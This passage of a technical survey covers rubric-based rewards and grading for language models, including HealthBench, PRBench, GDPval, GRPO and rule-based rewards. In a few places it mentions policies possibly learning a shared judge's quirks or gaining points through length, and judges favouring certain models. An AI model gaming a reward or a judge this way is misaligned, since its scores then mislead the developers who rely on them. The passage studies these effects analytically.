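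They trained Qwen3.5-4B on four sets of rubrics covering medicine, science and general requests. On average, it met 1.7 percentage points more of the criteria than the same model trained with GRPO on the weighted sum. The difference was −0.2 points for Qwen3.5-2B and +0.1 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each condition had only one training run, so chance differences between runs could account for much of the 1.7-point gain.

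The savings in judging may be more useful. The same model can predict which criterion would reveal most about the current answers, so the judge can skip the others. Qwen3.5-4B trained with half the criteria judged scored within 0.1 points of the version trained on a weighted sum of all of them. On medicine and science, each training step took 24% to 29% less time than when the same method was used with every criterion judged.

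### When the criteria don't decide

Suppose one answer gives a dose and recommends aspirin, while another only lists the warning signs. Under the fever rubric, the second scores higher, by 5 points to 4. If the penalty for recommending aspirin were 4 points instead of 6, the first would score higher, by 6 to 5. If the rubric's author had specified only that the penalty should be between 4 and 6, the rubric would not determine which answer scores higher, however well each criterion was defined and judged.

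Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, turn this into a general condition. Let x be the list of differences between two answers' scores on the criteria, and W the set of weightings that the rubric allows. The rubric supports the first answer only if

w · x > 0 for every w in W

and the second only if w · x < 0 for every w in W. In the example, the first answer's lead is 10 − 5 minus the penalty, which ranges from +1 to −1, so neither answer qualifies. The dry answer, by contrast, beats the warm one under any positive weights, because it is at least as good on every criterion and better on one. This relation is called *Pareto dominance*. If a rubric says nothing about the relative importance of its criteria, only a dominant answer can win.

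A judge may pick a winner anyway, without stating the assumption that choice requires. Pan and colleagues call this *silent value completion*. To measure it, they built TradeoffBench, which contains 4,200 pairs of answers to simple tasks such as addition and unit conversion. Its five criteria are correctness, completeness, format, concision and the use of a required word. In 1,345 pairs, each answer is better than the other on at least one criterion.

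In the main test, the judges received the exact result on each criterion but not the answers themselves. They could name a winner only under Pareto dominance. The rule explicitly banned weights, priorities and majority votes, and required the judges to report conflicts as undetermined. Six open models, running without reasoning, handled every dominant and equal pair correctly, but they named a winner in 9% (Mistral-Small-24B) to 81% (GLM-4-9B) of the conflicts.

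Pan and colleagues then swapped the order of the answers. Across the six models, 577 choices stayed with the same answer, and all of them favoured the one that was better on more criteria, even though the rule had banned deciding by majority vote. Other choices depended on position. In 766 of the conflicts, GLM-4-9B picked the same position both times, so it chose a different answer after the swap.

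With reasoning switched on, three open models broke the rule in only 2 of 9,720 judgments of conflicts, but they still had exact scores and an explicit rule. The next table shows how often reasoning judges named a winner when they had to read the answers themselves and apply the same rule. The test used 23 pairs of chatbot answers from MultiPref, a dataset of human preferences. For each pair, four people all saw the same conflict between helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness. Judges saw each pair in both orders.

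| Judge | Conflicts in simple tasks | Conflicts between chatbot answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-sol | 0 of 400 | 16 of 45 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 31 of 400 | 35 of 46 |
| Qwen3-8B | 84 of 400 | 25 of 46 |

The judges did follow the rule on the chatbot answers. They scored the criteria differently from the four people, and one answer was dominant by their scores, so they chose it. A better aggregation rule would not fix this problem, because it lies in how the judges scored the criteria.

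People's scores differ in the same way. Pan and colleagues applied the dominance rule to each MultiPref rater's own scores, and the result contradicted the rater's overall choice in 0.6% of 2,707 comparisons. When they used the average of the other raters' scores instead, the figure rose to 28.8%.

GPT-6.1-sol, the strongest judge, did badly on the simple tasks only when the prompt didn't specify how to handle trade-offs, and most rubrics don't specify this. Without that instruction, it named a winner in 176 of the 400 conflicts and gave no reason for favouring some criteria over others in 119 of them. A developer therefore can't count on a judge to point out that a rubric doesn't specify how to handle a trade-off. The figures don't show how often the problem occurs in practice, because Pan and colleagues selected these conflicts for the test.

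### Whether a reward can leave the choice open

An evaluator can leave two answers unranked, but a policy in training needs a reward for every answer. Giving equal rewards to undecided pairs doesn't avoid the choice. Suppose the fever rubric had no weights. An answer that gives only the dose beats one that gives the dose and recommends aspirin, but an answer that gives only the warning signs can't be ranked against either. If undecided pairs had to receive equal rewards, all three answers would get the same reward, and the policy would no longer learn to avoid recommending aspirin. Any reward that preserves the clear rankings must therefore rank some of the undecided pairs too.

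*Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* (Lan, Xiong et al., 2026) avoids a single weighted sum by training on one class of criteria at a time, such as completeness first and accuracy next. On held-out HealthBench prompts, a 4-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 0.716, compared with 0.690 for the weighted sum. But the results changed with the order of the classes, so the developer has to choose an order instead of weights.

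The reply is therefore right that training has to choose, but that doesn't justify leaving the choice unstated. Pan and colleagues ask evaluators who need a winner to state the extra assumption, a step they call *explicit completion*. The fever rubric's weights already make this assumption explicit, so a doctor can see that a response loses 6 points for recommending aspirin and argue for a larger penalty. An overall rating from a judge also settles the conflict, but it gives the doctor no weight to correct.

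Declaring an assumption makes it possible to test whether it is right. Pan and colleagues tested an assumption about criterion weights on HUMAINE, a dataset in which people compared chatbots on four criteria and also chose an overall winner. Pareto dominance settled 78.0% of the comparisons. Assuming that each criterion carries between 20% and 40% of the total weight settled another 2.5%. When people had a clear overall preference, these additional decisions contradicted it 3.9% of the time, compared with 0.9% for decisions based on dominance. The researchers could measure this added risk only because they knew which decisions depended on the assumption.

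A developer can run a similar check on a training rubric by recalculating the rewards with somewhat higher and lower weights and looking for answers whose ranking changes. For the fever rubric, the check would show that a point or two decides whether the answer that gives a dose and recommends aspirin ranks above the one that lists warning signs. A doctor shown that pair might decide that no number of points should make up for recommending aspirin, and ask for a veto instead.

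## Grading models against expert rubrics

Developers also use rubrics to compare finished models, which requires many prompts with criteria written by subject experts. The best-studied such collection is HealthBench, which Arora and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2025.

### How physicians built HealthBench

HealthBench tests models on 5,000 conversations about health. The model writes the next reply in each conversation, and GPT-4.1 judges it on each of that conversation's criteria. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, the conversations cover 26 specialties, 49 languages and seven themes, from emergency medicine to global health. *ClinConsensus* (2026), which describes a similar benchmark in Chinese, reports that 262 physicians wrote HealthBench's 48,562 criteria, with a median of 11 per conversation. Each criterion has a weight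 between −10 and +10.

Most HealthBench criteria apply to a single conversation, but 34 *consensus criteria* recur across many. In a rubric for the fever question, the correct dose would be a conversation-specific criterion, while advice on when to seek emergency care could be a consensus criterion. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used HealthBench's rubrics to grade Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear with search results, for 3,474 conversations. Those rubrics contained 41,180 criteria, of which 35,028 were specific to one conversation and 6,152 were consensus criteria. About 30% of all the criteria described content to avoid.

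Researchers can measure how consistently people apply a consensus criterion because they have thousands of verdicts on the same wording. But that wording has to be general enough to fit both a child's fever and an adult's chest pain. A conversation-specific criterion can name the exact dose, but researchers have far fewer verdicts with which to check whether physicians interpret it the same way.

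HealthBench also sorts its criteria into five axes: accuracy, completeness, communication quality, context awareness and instruction following. A developer can report a score for each. The judge grades the individual criteria rather than a general quality such as completeness, so the axes work differently from the similar-looking aspects used for summaries. Completeness might mean naming the warning signs for the fever question and something else for another question.

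### How often physicians disagree

OpenAI tested the judge, GPT-4.1, on the consensus criteria. For comparison, 186 physicians gave 60,896 verdicts on 29,511 cases, each pairing one reply with one criterion. GPT-4.1's macro F1 against those verdicts was 0.709. *Does the Citation Matter?* repeated the test on 3,000 cases and got 0.707, so the result is reproducible. However, the result doesn't cover the conversation-specific criteria, which made up 85% of the criteria in that study.

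In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed the same verdicts and found that physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. Nearly all cases had two physicians, so pairs agreed about 77.5% of the time. But physicians marked criteria as met 77% of the time, and two raters who did so at random at that rate would agree on about 65% of cases. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is therefore only about 0.37.

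Very little of this disagreement comes from some physicians being stricter than others. Differences between physicians accounted for 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and differences between criteria for 15.8%. Borgohain and Mariathas overstate case-specific disagreement by attributing the remaining 81.8% to it. Their statistical model has no term for the case, so the remainder also includes differences between replies that both physicians would pass and replies that both would fail.

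They also modelled disagreement directly and found that knowing which criterion was being applied explained only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variation in whether the physicians disagreed. They take this as a sign that better rubrics alone won't do much, but the figure measures only differences between the 34 criteria. It would be just as low if all 34 were equally unclear and rewriting them would help equally. Three language models voted on each requirement in these criteria and classed about 70% as matters of judgment rather than fact or procedure.

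Missing information had a clearer effect. Physicians had separately labelled some conversations by the kind of uncertainty they involved. Disagreement was 28.0% where the conversation lacked context or was ambiguously phrased, 13.4% where the medicine itself was uncertain, and 13.2% where there was no uncertainty. In the fever question, for example, if the parent doesn't give the child's age, one physician may picture a six-year-old and another a newborn, for whom any fever is urgent. They would then disagree about whether the reply sends the family to a doctor soon enough, however clearly the criterion is worded. Still, these labels explained only about 3.4% of the variation in disagreement, and most of it remains unexplained. Some may be individual inconsistency, which couldn't be measured because no physician graded the same case twice.

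### What agreement with physicians can show

When two physicians disagree, a judge can match only one of them. Suppose pairs of physicians grade 1,000 cases and disagree on 225. The best possible judge matches both physicians on the other 775 cases and one physician on each of the 225, so it matches 1,775 of 2,000 verdicts, or about 89%.

Disagreement between physicians limits macro F1 in the same way. With HealthBench's proportions and two physicians per case, a judge that was right whenever the physicians agreed would score between 0.80 and 0.86, depending on its verdicts in the disputed cases. GPT-4.1 scored 0.709, so by this calculation it must also have been wrong in a fair number of cases where the physicians agreed, although Borgohain and Mariathas suggest that its score mostly reflects the limit set by disagreement.

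Physicians compared with one another scored between 0.57 and 0.73, depending on the theme, so GPT-4.1 agrees with a physician about as well as a second physician would. This is limited evidence that GPT-4.1 grades correctly, because it doesn't show whose verdict was right when they disagreed. Also, when many physicians grade, their mistakes partly cancel out, whereas a single judge may repeat the same mistake on every model. If GPT-4.1 accepted "see a doctor if you are worried" as adequate advice about emergencies, every model that used the phrase would score higher than it should.

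### Law, finance and science

Other benchmarks use narrower criteria or none. For *PRBench*, Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025) collected 600 finance and 500 law tasks from 182 professionals, who wrote 19,356 criteria, 10 to 30 per task. Each criterion had to test one thing, contain all the information needed to judge it, and be objective enough for most readers to agree. The professionals worded faults as things a reply contains, such as discussing an irrelevant section of tax law, so the judge doesn't have to handle negation. They also chose one of six levels of importance before setting each exact weight, to make the weights more consistent.

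Other experts then reviewed the criteria and accepted 93.9% of them as accurate, relevant and well constructed. This acceptance rate gives little information about what the rubrics leave out. On 101 tasks, two experts and several language models judged replies from GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Agreement between the two experts, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.589. The cheapest adequate judge, o4-mini, had an average kappa of 0.603 with the experts.

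*ProfBench* (Wang, Jung and colleagues, 2025) uses still narrower criteria. It has 80 tasks in physics, chemistry, finance and consulting, each requiring a report of several pages. The 38 annotators spent 10 to 20 hours on each task, and reviewers marked 41.4% of their criteria as needing improvement at some stage. Most criteria concern reasoning or the retrieval of facts, and only 3% concern style. One criterion requires a memo on vaccine bonds to mention that breaching a liquidity policy could harm the issuer's credit rating. The judge receives only the reply and the criterion, not the task.

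Two more annotators regraded 1,127 pairs of replies and criteria. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, was 0.912. Narrow criteria probably explain some of this agreement, since finding a specific statement is easier than deciding whether a reply seeks enough context. They can't explain all of it, because *PRBench* has similar rules and much lower agreement. High agreement also doesn't show that a criterion matters. The same memo earns credit for stating that vaccines are among the most successful and cost-effective health investments. Annotators can easily agree on whether the memo says this, but an investor might not mind if it were left out.

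OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) takes another approach. Its 1,320 tasks come from professionals in 44 occupations, with an average of 14 years' experience, and call for documents such as spreadsheets, slides and design files. For 220 of the tasks, experts compared and ranked unlabelled pieces of work, including one by a human professional. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. The experts weren't always blind to the source, because Grok's work occasionally included its name.

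By comparing pieces of work, experts can catch faults that a rubric's author might not foresee. More than half of the PDFs that GPT-5 produced contained stray black squares, which an expert can penalise without a criterion for them. The score is also easy to interpret. Experts rated the work of Claude Opus 4.1, the best model tested, as good as or better than the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons. But each expert decides what counts as better, and they agreed only 71% of the time. Researchers can read the experts' reasons afterwards, but they can't trace a result to a criterion and correct its wording.

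| Benchmark | Tasks | Criteria | Agreement between experts | Agreement of an automated judge with experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 5,000 | 48,562 | macro F1 0.57 to 0.73 | macro F1 0.709 |
| PRBench | 1,100 | 19,356 | macro F1 0.813 | macro F1 0.801 |
| ProfBench | 80 | about 2,450 | Fleiss' kappa 0.912 | 0.782 (macro F1 minus a penalty for bias) |
| GDPval | 1,320 | none | 71% | 66% |

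The measures differ, so the table can't rank the four benchmarks by reliability. In each of the first two rows, the judge is close to the experts.

### Scores in autumn 2026

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has the company's most recent HealthBench results, corrected on 22 September. It also covers three variants. *Hard* contains difficult conversations, *Consensus* uses only the consensus criteria, and *Professional* consists of newer tasks for clinicians. The table gives scores out of 100, adjusted for length, with the unadjusted scores in brackets. The card's section on HealthBench doesn't name the judge.

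| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 56.5 (58.4) | 57.0 (55.6) | 58.3 (56.9) |
| Hard | 31.5 (33.8) | 33.1 (31.1) | 36.6 (34.2) |
| Consensus | 95.6 (95.7) | 95.5 (95.3) | 95.5 (95.4) |
| Professional | 51.8 (57.2) | 60.5 (64.1) | 64.7 (68.2) |

OpenAI adjusts scores for length because a longer reply has more chances to meet positive criteria. On the original HealthBench, a reply loses 2.99 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000, and shorter replies gain at the same rate. GPT-5.5 leads Astra by 1.5 points before the adjustment and trails it by 1.8 afterwards.

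OpenAI also believes that frontier models are approaching a "noise ceiling" on the original HealthBench, even though they score below 60. If so, much of the gap to 100 may reflect disputed criteria and judging errors, which better replies could not fix. The company recommends Professional instead because gains on it have better predicted gains on its internal health tests.

Scores for other developers' models are harder to interpret. AnotherWrapper's *HealthBench Professional*, an online leaderboard updated on 21 October 2026, puts Claude Sonnet 5.5 first with 69.2%, followed by Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 with 66%, Claude Opus 5.5 with 65.6% and GPT-6.1 Sol with 64.2%. But OpenAI's launch figures for Astra, as Vellum reports them, gave Fable 5 60.9%. This difference of about five points is larger than the gaps between the leading models, and it could come from the length adjustment,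 the judge or how each tester ran the model.

The published results for the other rubric benchmarks are about a year old. In November 2025, GPT-5 models had the top scores on *PRBench*, 0.51 in finance and 0.50 in law, with o4-mini as judge. GPT-5 led *ProfBench* in October 2025 with 65.9%.

### What a ten-point gain means

An answer that recommends aspirin loses 6 of 15 points on the fever rubric, or 40 on a scale of 100. A model that cut the share of its answers recommending aspirin from half to a quarter would therefore gain 10 points on average. Naming the warning signs is worth 5 of 15 points, so a model that named them in a further 30% of its answers would also gain 10. Both improvements raise the average score by the same amount, but a parent would have good reason to care which one the model had made.

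An average over many conversations also hides how a model performs on rare topics. *Making Medical AI Benchmarks Clinically Interpretable* (2026) identified 332 HealthBench conversations about mental health. More than a quarter concerned postpartum depression, while only about 15 (4.5%) concerned a suicidal crisis and about 3 (0.9%) concerned psychosis. A model could gain 10 points overall while getting worse at responding to psychosis, and the decline would not be visible in its score.

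On Professional, physicians' own answers scored 43.7 with GPT-5.4 as judge, according to Wizwand's *Medical Question Answering on HealthBench Professional*, a leaderboard from May 2026. It lists 48.1 for GPT-5.4 and 59 for ChatGPT for Clinicians, a version of the chatbot for medical staff. A ten-point difference is therefore more than twice the gap between the physicians and GPT-5.4. The physicians had unlimited time, web access and questions in their own specialties. But they were answering a clinical question, and the score depends on what the rubric lists. A brief reply that a colleague would find sufficient can lose points for leaving out things the colleague already knows.

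### Why scores from different set-ups don't compare

The scoring rule alone can change a result by ten points. PRBench uses a second formula for its category scores, which in effect awards points for avoiding faults and so raises the warm fever answer from 60 to 71. *ClinConsensus* has 30 criteria for each case and gives a score of 0 to any reply that meets fewer than 10.

Changing the criteria also changes a model's score. GPT-6 Astra scores 36.6 on Hard and 95.5 on Consensus, a gap that reflects the difference between the two sets more than Astra's ability. It matters who wrote the criteria, too. Wang and colleagues criticise an earlier benchmark, DeepResearch-Bench, because Gemini 2.5 Pro generated both its criteria and its reference answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro then received more than 97% of the available marks on every axis.

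If a new judge is stricter or more lenient than the old one, it can shift all the scores down or up without changing the ranking. But judges can also favour particular models. Wang and colleagues measure this with a *bias index*. For each of three models, they subtract the share of criteria that people marked as met from the share that the judge marked as met. The index is the largest of these differences minus the smallest. If a judge overrates o3 by 4 points, rates DeepSeek R1 correctly and underrates Grok 4 by 1, the index is 5, and Grok 4 could be up to 5 points better than o3 without scoring higher. Wang and colleagues also found that judges generally became more biased with more reasoning effort, even as their agreement with people improved.

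To compare an old model with a new one, both must be graded with the same criteria, scoring rule, judge and judge settings. If the judge or rubric changes, a developer who has saved the models' replies can grade them again, but researchers who have only the published averages can't.

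## Training a model on rubric rewards

A benchmark score is an average over thousands of prompts, whereas training depends on comparing a few answers to the same prompt.

### One training step

With a rubric reward, a step usually goes like this:

1. The policy writes several answers to a prompt, often 8 or 16.
2. The judge gives a verdict on each criterion for each answer.
3. The aggregation rule turns each answer's verdicts into one reward.
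4. The training algorithm compares each reward with the others in the group.
5. An update makes answers that scored above the group's average more probable and the rest less probable.

Many developers use GRPO for the last two stages. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it as a variant of an older method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO). PPO trains a second model, called a critic, to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO uses the average of the group instead, which saves memory. Each answer receives an *advantage*:

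advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose a longer fever rubric has five equally weighted criteria, and four answers meet one, two, three and four of them. Their rewards are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of about 0.224. The first answer's advantage is (0.2 − 0.5)/0.224, or −1.34, and the others get −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Some software divides by 3 instead of 4 when it calculates the standard deviation, which gives −1.16, −0.39, 0.39 and 1.16. *OR Else* (2026) lists this convention, the size of the group and the variety of its rewards among the things that affect how informative the advantages are.

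The update raises the probability of the third and fourth answers and lowers that of the first two, with larger changes for answers whose advantage is further from zero. GRPO keeps PPO's limit on how far one update can shift these probabilities, and developers often add a penalty to keep the model from drifting too far from the original.

GRPO applies an answer's advantage to every word in it. Suppose that, under the original fever rubric, a group contains the warm answer, which scores 9/15 (0.6), and three answers that only list the warning signs, which each score 5/15 (0.33). The warm answer's advantage is 1.73, so the update makes both its dose and its line about aspirin more probable, even though the judge correctly marked the aspirin line as a fault. The policy can learn to keep the dose and drop the aspirin only if some answer in a group gives the dose without the aspirin.

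*Rubrics Beyond Evaluation* (2026) presents a method intended to keep more of the rubric's information. It groups criteria by the capability they test, helps the policy learn the capabilities it lacks, and protects the gains in each capability during the update. On scientific questions, the largest reported gains are 7.43 points over the initial policy and 7.60 points over reinforcement learning that ignores the rubric's structure.

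If all the answers to a prompt earn the same reward, each reward equals the mean and every advantage is 0. (A small constant in the denominator prevents division by zero.) The policy then gets no training signal from the rewards. This happens when every answer meets all the criteria or every answer meets none. It also happens when answers get different verdicts that add up to the same reward, which is the problem Yazdani and colleagues set out to fix.

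Dividing by the standard deviation can give small differences in reward the same effect as large ones. Rewards of 0.50, 0.51, 0.52 and 0.53 produce almost the same advantages as 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. If the judge returns probabilities, small random differences between equally good answers can therefore change the policy as much as real differences in quality. Yes-or-no verdicts avoid these tiny gaps, but a single wrong verdict can still reverse the order of two answers.

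### Constitutional AI and Rule Based Rewards

Developers trained models on written principles, as in Constitutional AI, before they trained them on rubrics. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) object in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* that a principle such as "choose the response that is less harmful" leaves the model to decide what counts as harm. An earlier system, Sparrow, had more specific rules, but its developers needed more than 14,000 human-annotated conversations to train a reward model on those rules.

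Mu and colleagues at OpenAI had also found a problem with human feedback. Some annotators ranking answers to people who mentioned self-harm favoured those that gave a US suicide hotline number, which would not have helped users elsewhere. Correcting such a preference often means collecting new labels.

Their method breaks a safety policy into *propositions*, which are yes-or-no statements such as "contains a short apology" or "contains judgmental language". Rules then rank the combinations. For a request for criminal advice, a brief apology with a refusal is ideal, a refusal that scolds the user is less good, and an answer that complies is unacceptable. A language model estimates the probability that each proposition is true, and the policy receives

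total reward = helpfulness score + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + wₙφₙ

The helpfulness score comes from a preference reward model trained without unsafe requests. Each φ is a feature, either the probability of one proposition or of a whole class such as "ideal", and each w is the weight of a feature. There are about 20 features for each type of response.

The researchers fitted the weights instead of setting them by hand. They asked a model for answers of known quality, such as one perfect refusal, two flawed ones and one that complied, and chose weights so that the total reward ranked them correctly. A reward model that scores only helpfulness may rate the answer that complies highest, so the rules have to outweigh that score. The researchers needed human labels for only 518 answers, which they used to tune the judge's prompts. The smallest judge model judged 43.8% of propositions correctly and the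 largest 93.6%.

The model trained on rubric rewards scored 97.1 on a measure that combines safety and usefulness, compared with 91.7 for a model trained on human feedback about safety and 95.8 for one trained on helpfulness alone. Its lead over the better baseline was therefore only 1.3 points.

The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) notes that Anthropic and Google turned AI preferences into reward models, whereas OpenAI used the judged propositions directly in training. Later rubric rewards share this direct use with OpenAI's Rule Based Rewards. The main difference is that OpenAI's rules covered whole categories of request and supplemented a preference reward model, while a prompt-specific rubric can replace that model.

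### Rubrics as Rewards

Gunjal and colleagues at Scale AI trained with rubric rewards on about 20,000 medical and 20,000 scientific prompts. GPT-4o wrote the medical rubrics and o3-mini wrote the scientific ones, both using reference answers. Each rubric has 7.5 criteria on average, with labels ranging from "essential" to "pitfall".

One published rubric shows how a faulty prompt can lead to a faulty reward. The prompt is a question about how well boric acid dissolves in two liquids and how "immulcifiers" could change this. That isn't a word (it is presumably a misspelling of "emulsifiers"), but the rubric gives 4 points for explaining what immulcifiers do. An answer that questioned the word could lose those points. The reference answer was one sentence about which liquid dissolves more, so o3-mini had to come up with most of the seven criteria.

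The policy was Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. For every prompt it wrote 16 answers, GPT-4o-mini judged them, and GRPO updated the policy, for 300 steps in all. Gunjal and colleagues trained separate copies with five kinds of reward:

- *Plain rating*: the judge reads the prompt and answer and gives a score from 1 to 10.
- *Rating with a reference*: the judge also reads the reference answer.
- *General rubric*: the judge applies the same four criteria to every prompt (correct, complete, concise and useful), all with equal weight.
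- *Prompt-specific rubric, explicit*: a weighted sum of the verdicts.
- *Prompt-specific rubric, implicit*: one rating for the whole rubric.

The implicit version did best overall. It scored up to 31% higher than the plain rating on HealthBench and up to 7% higher on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions. These are relative gains, so a rise from 20 to 26.2 would count as 31%. It also beat the rating with a reference by a small but consistent margin.

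The general rubric did worse than the prompt-specific ones, which Gunjal and colleagues attribute to requirements and common mistakes that generic criteria miss. That is plausible, but the prompt-specific rubrics also contain facts from the reference answers, which the general rubric lacks. Some of the difference may come from those facts rather than from writing a separate rubric for each prompt.

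In the main comparison, GPT-4o-mini was both the training judge and the HealthBench evaluator, so the rubric-trained policy may have learned the judge's quirks, as with OnlineRubrics. The policy trained on plain ratings could have learned them too, so the shared judge is more reason to doubt the gains over the untrained model than the gap between the two kinds of reward.

### What the reference answer contributes

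A smaller experiment separates the rubric from the reference answer. Gunjal and colleagues trained a model on 3,500 HealthBench prompts, for which physicians had already written rubrics, and tested it on 1,000 others.

| Training method | HealthBench score (%) |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers, without a reward | 20.4 |
| Plain rating | 23.9 |
| Rating with a reference answer | 31.7 |
| Synthetic rubrics written without a reference | 32.0 |
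| Human rubrics | 34.8 |
| Synthetic rubrics written with a reference | 35.9 |

Compared with the plain rating, a rubric written without a reference adds 8.1 points, showing the judge a reference adds 7.8, and using a reference to write the rubric adds 12.0. The gains from rubrics and references therefore overlap, but references seem to help more when they are used to write the rubric than when the judge reads them. A developer who already has good reference answers should expect to gain about 4 points more by turning them into rubrics than by showing them to the judge.

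The claim that even the weakest rubric method "significantly surpasses" rating with a reference is based on a lead of 0.3 points (32.0 against 31.7). The table has no confidence intervals or repeated training runs. Apparently the same set-up, with o3-mini writing rubrics from reference answers, scores 35.9 in this comparison and 37.2 in another, so differences between runs could easily be larger than 0.3 points.

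The human rubrics came second, 1.1 points behind the synthetic ones, even though physicians also wrote the rubrics for the test. This comparison again relies on single scores, but it suggests that synthetic rubrics can be about as useful for training when a good reference answer is available. It doesn't show that the synthetic criteria are medically sound.

The other comparison varied the parts of the rubric.

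| Rubric used in training | HealthBench score (%) |
|---|---|
| Essential criteria only | 34.9 |
| All criteria | 37.2 |
| All criteria except pitfalls | 37.2 |
| All criteria, without importance labels | 38.8 |

Adding criteria beyond the essential ones seems to help, but labelling their importance doesn't, and leaving out the pitfalls makes no difference. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that pitfalls don't help because models are poor at predicting which mistakes others will make. Their examples suggest another possible reason. A pitfall is meant to name something to avoid, as the immulcifier rubric does with "must not incorrectly assume". But a medical rubric, about treating a patient whose blood is too acidic, has the pitfall "Does not mention the risks associated with rapid overcorrection". Taken literally, this criterion is met by an answer that leaves out the warning. If the judge received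 such wording unchanged, some pitfalls would have rewarded the mistakes they were meant to penalize.

Rubrics also made the choice of judge matter less. With a 7-billion-parameter judge, the policy scored 26.7% when the judge used a rubric and 22.0% when the judge gave plain ratings. With a 14-billion-parameter judge, the scores were nearly equal, at 25.0% and 24.9%, though the benefit did not shrink steadily as judges grew.

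### Checklists and preference optimisation

A rubric can also label pairs of answers for *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), marking one answer as chosen and the other as rejected. DPO adjusts the policy to make the chosen answer more probable relative to the rejected one, so the rubric doesn't have to supply a reward at each training step.

In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct using checklists for 130,000 instructions from real chatbot conversations. Small models first wrote answers of varying quality. A 72-billion-parameter model then wrote yes-or-no questions covering the ways an answer could fail and gave each question a weight from 0 to 100. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote two answers to each instruction, and the large model scored them on every question. Where a program could check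 the requirement in a question, the program's result counted for half the score.

The researchers kept only the 40% of pairs that differed most on at least one question, because a model learns little from pairs that barely differ, much as GRPO learns nothing from equal rewards. They also added a general requirement that the answer address the request directly, because early versions sometimes wrote an overview of an answer instead of the answer itself.

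For comparison, two preference reward models, Skywork and ArmoRM, also labelled pairs, as did the same 72-billion-parameter model using plain ratings. IFEval contains instructions that a program can check. Its loose version, unlike the strict one, tidies the answer slightly before checking it. The FollowBench column gives the share of answers that meet every constraint.

| Pairs labelled by | IFEval, loose | IFEval, strict | InfoBench | FollowBench | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
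|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 75.0 | 72.5 | 78.1 | 71.4 | 36.2 | 51.3 |
| Plain ratings | 73.0 | 68.9 | 76.1 | 70.3 | 33.4 | 51.0 |
| ArmoRM | 73.8 | 70.2 | 83.5 | 70.4 | 38.1 | 50.8 |
| Skywork | 75.8 | 68.0 | 82.0 | 69.5 | 41.5 | 55.1 |
| Checklists | 77.3 | 72.6 | 84.1 | 75.3 | 37.1 | 54.6 |

The paper's title overstates these results. Training on checklists was the only method that lowered none of the scores, and it produced the model that best followed stated constraints. Skywork led by 4.4 points on AlpacaEval, which uses everyday requests, and was slightly ahead on Arena-Hard. This fits the OpenRubrics finding that rubrics help most when a prompt contains explicit requirements.

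One example suggests why plain ratings did worse than checklists from the same model. Asked to translate "Hello how are you doing?" into Spanish, the policy wrote one correct translation and one string of fragments from several languages. Both got a plain rating of 100, but with the checklist, the judge gave the correct translation 95.2 and the fragments 0.

The checklist scores predicted people's preferences about safety less accurately than either reward model, with 71.4% accuracy compared with 93.0% for Skywork and 90.5% for ArmoRM. Viswanathan and colleagues warn against using checklists in place of safety training. Yet training on the checklist scores produced a better instruction follower, so accuracy in predicting preferences is a poor guide to a reward's usefulness in training.

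Applying the checklists took much longer than training the policy. The judge gave 25 scores for each question and averaged them, which took about 92 hours on a machine with eight high-end processors, compared with about three hours for training. Using five scores per question cut the judging time by more than half and kept most of the benefit.

### All criteria or a share of them

In reinforcement learning, combining a rubric's criteria into one reward raises a question for instruction following that it doesn't for general advice, because a user who asks for five things usually wants all five. *AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) applies this principle in a benchmark of 1,645 conversations with rubrics written by human experts. A response passes only if it meets every criterion. One rubric, for a guide to hikes in the Ozarks, has seven criteria, including one that requires bold, italic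 and underlined headings. A response whose headings were only bold failed, even though it met the other six criteria.

He and colleagues, most of them at Meta, also trained Llama 4 Maverick on rubric rewards. They first trained two helper models from it, one to write rubrics and one to judge answers. The judge's agreement with human verdicts (F1) rose from 0.515 to 0.728, about the same as o3-mini's. They added two criteria to the training rubrics against responses that contain self-praise or break off mid-sentence.

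They then compared three rewards. The *all-or-nothing* reward is 1 if the response meets every criterion and 0 otherwise. The *fractional* reward is the share of criteria met, and the *hybrid* is the average of the other two. The hiking guide would earn 0, 0.86 and 0.43.

| Reward | Average AdvancedIF score |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 51.4 |
| Fractional | 53.6 |
| Hybrid | 55.7 |
| All-or-nothing | 58.1 |

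He et al. suggest that the strict reward pushes the policy to satisfy every criterion, and that fractional rewards may be more affected by the judge's errors on individual criteria. The test is also all-or-nothing, so it favours the strict reward.

As with a veto, the policy learns nothing when every response in a group fails. If each of eight responses has a 10% chance of meeting every criterion, all eight fail 43% of the time (0.9⁸). Maverick already passed about half of the benchmark, so it was a good candidate for a strict reward. A weaker model might do better with partial credit at first.

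Rao and Callison-Burch used partial credit to train a much smaller model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, on 402 of AdvancedIF's prompts. On 81 prompts kept out of training, the average share of points rose from 0.756 to 0.795, and the number of perfect responses rose from 21 to 30. They used the same 81 prompts to choose which version of the policy to keep, which tends to inflate the scores. The responses also became a third shorter, so the policy did not gain points by writing more.

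### Rubrics for style

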